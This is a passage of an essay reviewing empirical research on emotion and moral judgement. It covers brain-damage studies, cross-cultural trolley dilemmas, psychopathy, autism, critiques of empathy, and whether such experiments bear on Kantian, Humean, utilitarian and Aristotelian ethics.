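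Six patients is a small sample, but other groups have found the same pattern. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reviews several of these studies. In one, healthy people whose skin showed stronger signs of arousal were less likely to approve of the harm, and patients showed no such arousal before approving. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the reverse in patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for memory and for imagining scenes. These patients showed more arousal than the comparison group and approved of fewer sacrifices.

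So feeling does seem to influence what people think about the hard cases, but it is less clear that the ventromedial patients differ from other people only in feeling less. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with this damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple explanation in terms of altered emotional responsiveness will not work. Koenigs and colleagues had already proposed a more complicated one, that the damage weakens concern for others but leaves people irritable when provoked. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, the patients also judge acts mainly by their outcomes, and tend to overlook a failed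 attempt to poison a colleague. Mill and Kant would both think the patients had missed something, though it isn't obviously a feeling.

In the easy cases, people who hardly feel guilt or compassion still knew that it is wrong to abandon a baby for convenience. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that these people relied on explicit rules they still remembered, but they had learned those rules before their injuries, when their emotions were normal. Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied a small group injured in childhood and found them more willing than other people to approve of harming someone for selfish reasons. This fits the idea that people need feeling to learn morality but can manage with less feeling afterwards.

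Even if a feeling stops people from pushing the stranger, it need not be sympathy for him. Many people would hate to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, even knowing the blade retracts. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) varied both how unpleasant an act would be to perform and how much suffering it would cause. Each had a large, separate effect on how wrong people thought the act was. Miller and his colleagues suggest that we may judge an act partly by imagining doing it, rather than suffering it. Such reluctance can be a useful safeguard, but it isn't much like the concern for persons Kant had in mind.

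### Do people everywhere judge the same way?

Most early studies tested Americans or Western Europeans. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked 27,502 people in 45 countries to rate, from 1 to 9, how acceptable it was to kill someone to save others. People found it less acceptable if the killer had to use personal force, such as pushing, than if he could use a switch. In the trolley version, the difference was 0.59 points in the countries the researchers call Western, 0.85 in those they call Eastern and 1.10 in those they call Southern.

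These averages come from only 1,569 people. The researchers excluded 80.6% of their sample from the main analysis, mostly because those participants already knew about trolley problems or failed attention checks. The effect of personal force also appeared when the researchers included everyone.

Greene had earlier found that personal force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect. Bago and colleagues confirmed this in the Western countries. In the main analysis, the results for the other two groups of countries were inconclusive, partly because too few participants there remained after the exclusions.

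People differ much more in how readily they accept any sacrifice. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 70,000 responses to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. People in every country ranked the three in the same order, but they were less willing to accept a sacrifice where it is hard to form new relationships, perhaps because refusing to sacrifice anyone reassures existing friends and relatives. Both studies mainly reached people with internet access. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that villagers in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua preferred utilitarian answers less strongly than Canadians did.

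A reaction that people share in so many countries probably has a common psychological source, but neither study measured emotion, so we can't tell from them whether that source is a feeling. The studies also don't show that the reaction is correct, because people everywhere can share a mistake, as they do with optical illusions.

### Willingness to sacrifice and concern for everyone

Researchers usually call the decision to push the stranger "utilitarian". But someone might approve of it because he cares about all six people equally, as Bentham and Mill thought we should, or merely because he doesn't much care what happens to the one.

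In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) introduced the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire that measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately. People rate nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four concern instrumental harm, or harming some people to help others. One of these, as *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* quotes it, is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would help to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, which is equal concern for everyone's good. One is that a person must sacrifice a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency, and another is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one.

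In the general population the two attitudes were largely independent. People with more empathic concern (care for others in distress) scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with more psychopathic traits were more willing to accept instrumental harm. Bago and colleagues also gave their participants the scale. Participants who found the sacrifices more acceptable tended to score higher on instrumental harm (a correlation of 0.40 to 0.45), but acceptability was only weakly correlated with impartial beneficence (0.05 to 0.20).

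This is a serious problem for Greene's general claim. His dilemmas measure willingness to break a rule against harming people, and he has fairly good evidence that emotion reduces that willingness. But they hardly measure concern for everyone, which leads a utilitarian to think that killing one person to save five could be right. That concern seems to accompany warm feeling.

People who have given a kidney to a stranger are a good test, because they have done what one of the statements recommends. Paige Amormino and colleagues (2022) compared 61 donors with 58 similar people who had not donated. The donors agreed more with impartial beneficence, but not with instrumental harm. Greene could reply that ordinary people hold only fragments of utilitarianism, and that a consistent utilitarian has to accept both parts. The theory does require both. But if ordinary people hold only fragments of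 it, studies of whether they would push a stranger can't show what makes someone a utilitarian.

### Can people judge morally without caring?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotion, little guilt and disregard for other people. If moral judgement depends on feeling for others, people with psychopathy should be bad at it.

For years the main evidence that psychopaths' moral judgement is impaired came from the moral–conventional task. Children as young as three think that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, psychopathic offenders failed to separate the two kinds of rule. Blair's explanation was that they don't empathise with victims, so they see no reason not to hurt people except that it is forbidden. But as Neil Levy notes in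 *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), they tended to say that every violation was wrong, even when an authority allowed it. If they had thought that all rules were conventions, they should have said that violations were all right with an authority's permission. Perhaps the offenders were trying to make a good impression.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, designed a version in which this strategy would not work. They told 109 prisoners that half of the acts on a list were wrong only because of a rule, and asked them to pick those acts out. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some aspects of psychopathy did, as did IQ. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

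The task also has problems. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) found that many people think it was acceptable to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when the rules allowed it. So adults without psychopathy also treat the wrongness of some harms as depending on authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* has several sections on whether the task identifies moral judgements.

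Someone could also sort the list correctly just by knowing what society thinks. R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that by "wrong" they mean only "what other people call wrong". A prisoner may know which column hitting belongs in and still see no reason not to hit anyone. Philosophers who hold that a sincere moral judgement must motivate a person to some extent will deny that he has made one. Others will say that he has made the judgement and doesn't care. The experiment cannot settle which description is better, because both groups agree about everything he knows and does.

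Later studies have found some differences in judgement, depending on the questions asked. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* distinguishes injuring people from frightening or upsetting them, and reports that psychopathic traits affect judgements about causing distress, which the usual dilemmas don't isolate. An ordinary trolley question also can't show whether a person approves of a sacrifice because it saves lives or because the rule against killing means little to him. *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, varied the dilemmas to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for doing nothing. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to the norms. *Rational, emotional, or both* reports that different components of psychopathy predict opposite choices,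 which would explain why earlier results conflicted.

It is much clearer that psychopathy affects what people do. In research that Dolan (2025) describes in *Psychopathic individuals recognize unfairness but are less likely to punish it*, people with more psychopathic traits could tell that someone had acted unfairly but were less willing to punish him, especially when it would cost them something.

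A person can know a good deal about right and wrong while caring very little about it, but that knowledge may still depend on other people's feelings. Greene and Young (2020), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, discuss Blair's theory that psychopathy begins with a fault in the amygdala, a part of the brain that helps us learn from reward and punishment. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone cry, and so learn to avoid making people cry. A child who isn't bothered by crying would have to learn the rule from adults who are.

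People with psychopathy seem to lack the unmoved helper's concern to do what is right. She may look rather like them because she feels no warmth towards her neighbour, but she concluded that she ought to help him and made some sacrifice to do so.

### Kennett on autism and duty

Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that moral concern does not depend on empathy. Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking and feeling. If moral agency required readily sharing other people's feelings, as Hume's account of sympathy seems to imply, we would expect autistic people to behave like psychopaths, but they don't. Many are unusually conscientious. They want to know what they ought to do, work it out from principles when they can't sense it, and are upset when they learn they have hurt someone. Psychopathic people, by contrast, may read others well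 enough to manipulate them. Kennett concluded that moral agents need to care about acting on reasons, and that Kant explains this better than Hume.

The behaviour Kennett describes is real, but her argument doesn't separate working out what someone feels from being moved by it, and people call both empathy. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues (2008) showed photographs of people in emotional situations to a small group of adults with Asperger syndrome, then a separate diagnosis and now part of autism. The participants were worse than other people at identifying the emotions but felt just as much concern. If that result is right, the people in Kennett's examples may care about others much as Hume described, and have trouble only working out what others need.

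Some of the difficulty may not come from autism itself. Perhaps half of autistic people have alexithymia, which is trouble identifying one's own feelings, and many people with alexithymia are not autistic. Geoffrey Bird and colleagues (2010) found that alexithymia, not autism, explained why some people's brains responded less to another person's pain. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links alexithymia to approval of sacrificing one person to save others, through weaker concern for the victim.

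The autistic sociologist Damian Milton objects to the view that autistic people lack empathy. In 2012 he pointed out that non-autistic people are often just as bad at understanding autistic people, so the difficulty is mutual. Catherine Crompton and colleagues (2025) had 311 people pass a story along a chain, and found that autistic and non-autistic people conveyed the same amount of it. They tested communication rather than empathy, but their result makes it harder to assume that autistic people have a general social deficit.

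Victoria McGeer criticised Kennett on different grounds. She agreed that autistic people can be moral agents, but thought that many of them are moved by a passion for order, which is also a feeling. Kennett could answer that Kant also needs the moral agent to feel something, namely respect. Kennett's argument still shows something useful, though narrower than she intended. People can be morally serious without being quick to sense what others feel, but she has not shown that they could be so without caring about anyone.

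### Does empathy mislead us?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Paul Bloom have both argued that morality would be better with less empathy, by which they mean feeling what someone else feels. Prinz argued in *Against Empathy* (2011) that we can judge something wrong without it, as when we condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim. He also thinks that empathy motivates people less than anger or guilt does, and that it favours those who are near us, similar to us or attractive. Bloom, in a book with the same title (2016), compares empathy to a spotlight because it shows us one person vividly and hides everyone else.

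Bloom's best example is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995). They told people about Sheri, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her more comfortable. Those asked to imagine how she felt were much more likely to move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who needed the treatment more. The glad helper would make the same mistake if she persuaded the doctor to see her neighbour before sicker patients she had never met.

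The best-known evidence about charity is less secure. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people five dollars to fill in a questionnaire, then invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. On average, people gave $2.38 after reading about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people, and $1.43 after reading both. Philosophers and charities have often cited this as proof that we care more about one identified person than about large numbers of people.

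Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and found no difference between donations for the identified child and donations for victims described by statistics. The donations were imaginary, so the result might differ with real money. But an earlier meta-analysis by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) had found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and how much people helped, and Maier and colleagues found signs that journals had published the positive results selectively. The large effect found in 2007 was probably exceptional. Maier and colleagues suggest that people are insensitive to numbers, and give about the same whether one child needs help or millions do. Bloom could still complain that our sympathy doesn't grow with the need, but not that identifying one victim doubles what we give.

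The original study is poor evidence that calculation should replace feeling. In one experiment, Small and colleagues taught some people about the bias before asking them to give. These people gave less to Rokia and no more to the others, so their giving was more consistent but less generous. In another experiment, doing some arithmetic beforehand had a similar effect.

### How much does disgust distort?

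Disgust seemed to distort moral judgement even more clearly. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt (2005) hypnotised people to feel disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". These people then read short stories about wrongdoing, and judged the wrongdoers more harshly if the story contained the word. A few even found fault with a student who had chosen discussion topics that would interest everyone. Other researchers reported similar effects from foul smells, dirty desks and bitter drinks.

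Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 such studies, including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made judgements harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. When they corrected for the tendency to publish positive results, the effect was −0.01, essentially zero. Smells and tastes had seemed to have the largest effect, but Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) found no effect when eleven laboratories repeated the bitter drink experiment on more than a thousand people.

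Because bad smells make little difference to moral judgements, philosophers who say that feeling distorts judgement have lost one of their favourite examples. Those who say that feeling produces judgement would also have expected extra feeling to make more difference.

The experiments tested disgust unrelated to the act people were judging, so they leave open whether disgust at the act itself makes people condemn it, as Bentham thought it did with sex between men. Even there, believing that the act is harmful may matter more. Royzman (2011) reports earlier research on reactions to spitting at the dinner table and to incest between siblings. Whether people thought the act did harm predicted their moral condemnation better than how bad it made them feel.

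### Less feeling or better feeling?

Neither Prinz nor Bloom wants people to judge without feeling. Prinz thinks moral judgements consist of emotions such as anger and guilt. Bloom's book is subtitled *The Case for Rational Compassion*, and by compassion he means caring about people without sharing their pain. Nurses, for example, should care about their patients, but they would soon be exhausted if they felt every patient's distress.

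An Aristotelian can therefore accept most of what they say. Someone who moves Sheri ahead of sicker children feels the right thing towards her and too little for the others. Hume noticed the same bias and thought we correct it by taking a more general point of view. For both the Aristotelian and Hume, the remedy is to widen the feeling or restrain it, and Bloom recommends much the same.

Helen Weng and colleagues (2013) had volunteers spend two weeks practising wishing other people well, including strangers and people they found difficult. The volunteers then played a game with real money, and spent nearly twice as much on helping an unfairly treated player as volunteers who had instead practised controlling their own emotions. But only 41 people took part, and school programmes that teach emotional skills have had modest effects on behaviour. Studies of people who gave a kidney to a stranger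 are more impressive. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) found that these donors' brains respond more strongly than other people's to frightened faces, the opposite of what researchers usually find in psychopathy. Kruti Vekaria and colleagues (2017) found that donors' generosity also falls off less as the person they could help becomes more socially distant. So strong feeling need not be narrow, though nobody knows whether the donors were taught to feel this way or always did.

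Bloom could fairly answer that we can't wait for everyone to become like the kidney donors. Hospitals use waiting lists with fixed rules because even kind doctors have favourites. Aristotle would not object, since he thought people need good laws as well as good characters.

### From how we judge to how we ought to judge

Greene and Peter Singer have argued that the research gives us reason to distrust the judgements typical of Kantians. On their evolutionary explanation, people long lived in small groups where violence was always at close quarters, so we inherited an emotional alarm that responds to pushing someone but not to flipping a switch. They think it makes no moral difference whether we kill with our hands or with a switch, so we should ignore the alarm and choose the action that saves more lives.

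Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, replies that the brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. If we distrust a judgement merely because emotion produced it, we assume that emotion is unreliable, which is what Greene and Singer have to show. If we distrust it because it responds to something irrelevant, the argument depends on the claim that personal force is irrelevant. This is a moral claim, which we reach by thinking about cases rather than by looking at brains.

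Berker is right about the scans, but he allows experiments a larger role than his title suggests. Hardly anyone who refuses to push the stranger gives the muscular effort as a reason. They say it would be murder, or that it would be using him. Bago and colleagues have shown that effort matters to people all the same, and nobody could have been sure of this by introspection. Greene made roughly this reply in a later article. He accepts that we need a moral premise, but thinks it can be one nearly everybody shares, with the experiment supplying the surprising part of the argument.

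Even so, the argument doesn't support Greene's conclusion, because an experiment can show that two of our judgements are inconsistent but not which one we should give up. If we became convinced that there is no moral difference between hitting the switch and pushing the man, we could conclude that both are permissible or that neither is. Berker notes that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make these cases famous, came to think in 2008 that a bystander must not turn the trolley.

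If evolution explains why we recoil from violence, it presumably also explains why we care about suffering, so a utilitarian can't discredit the first feeling by describing its origins without casting doubt on the second. Singer thinks reason alone can establish that everyone's good matters equally. If he is right, his case for utilitarianism rests on that argument and would be just as strong without the brain-scanning experiments.

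Experiments can contribute more when a moral philosopher makes a claim about what people are like. Kant said that motives other than duty will lead people to act against the moral law more often than in accordance with it. Mill thought that the worth of a disposition depends on the conduct it usually produces, and researchers could test whether sympathetic people treat strangers better or worse than dutiful people do. But even if both groups treated strangers equally well, Kant would still attribute moral worth only to those who acted from duty, Aristotle would still prefer those who were glad to help, and no further experiment would show which of them was right.
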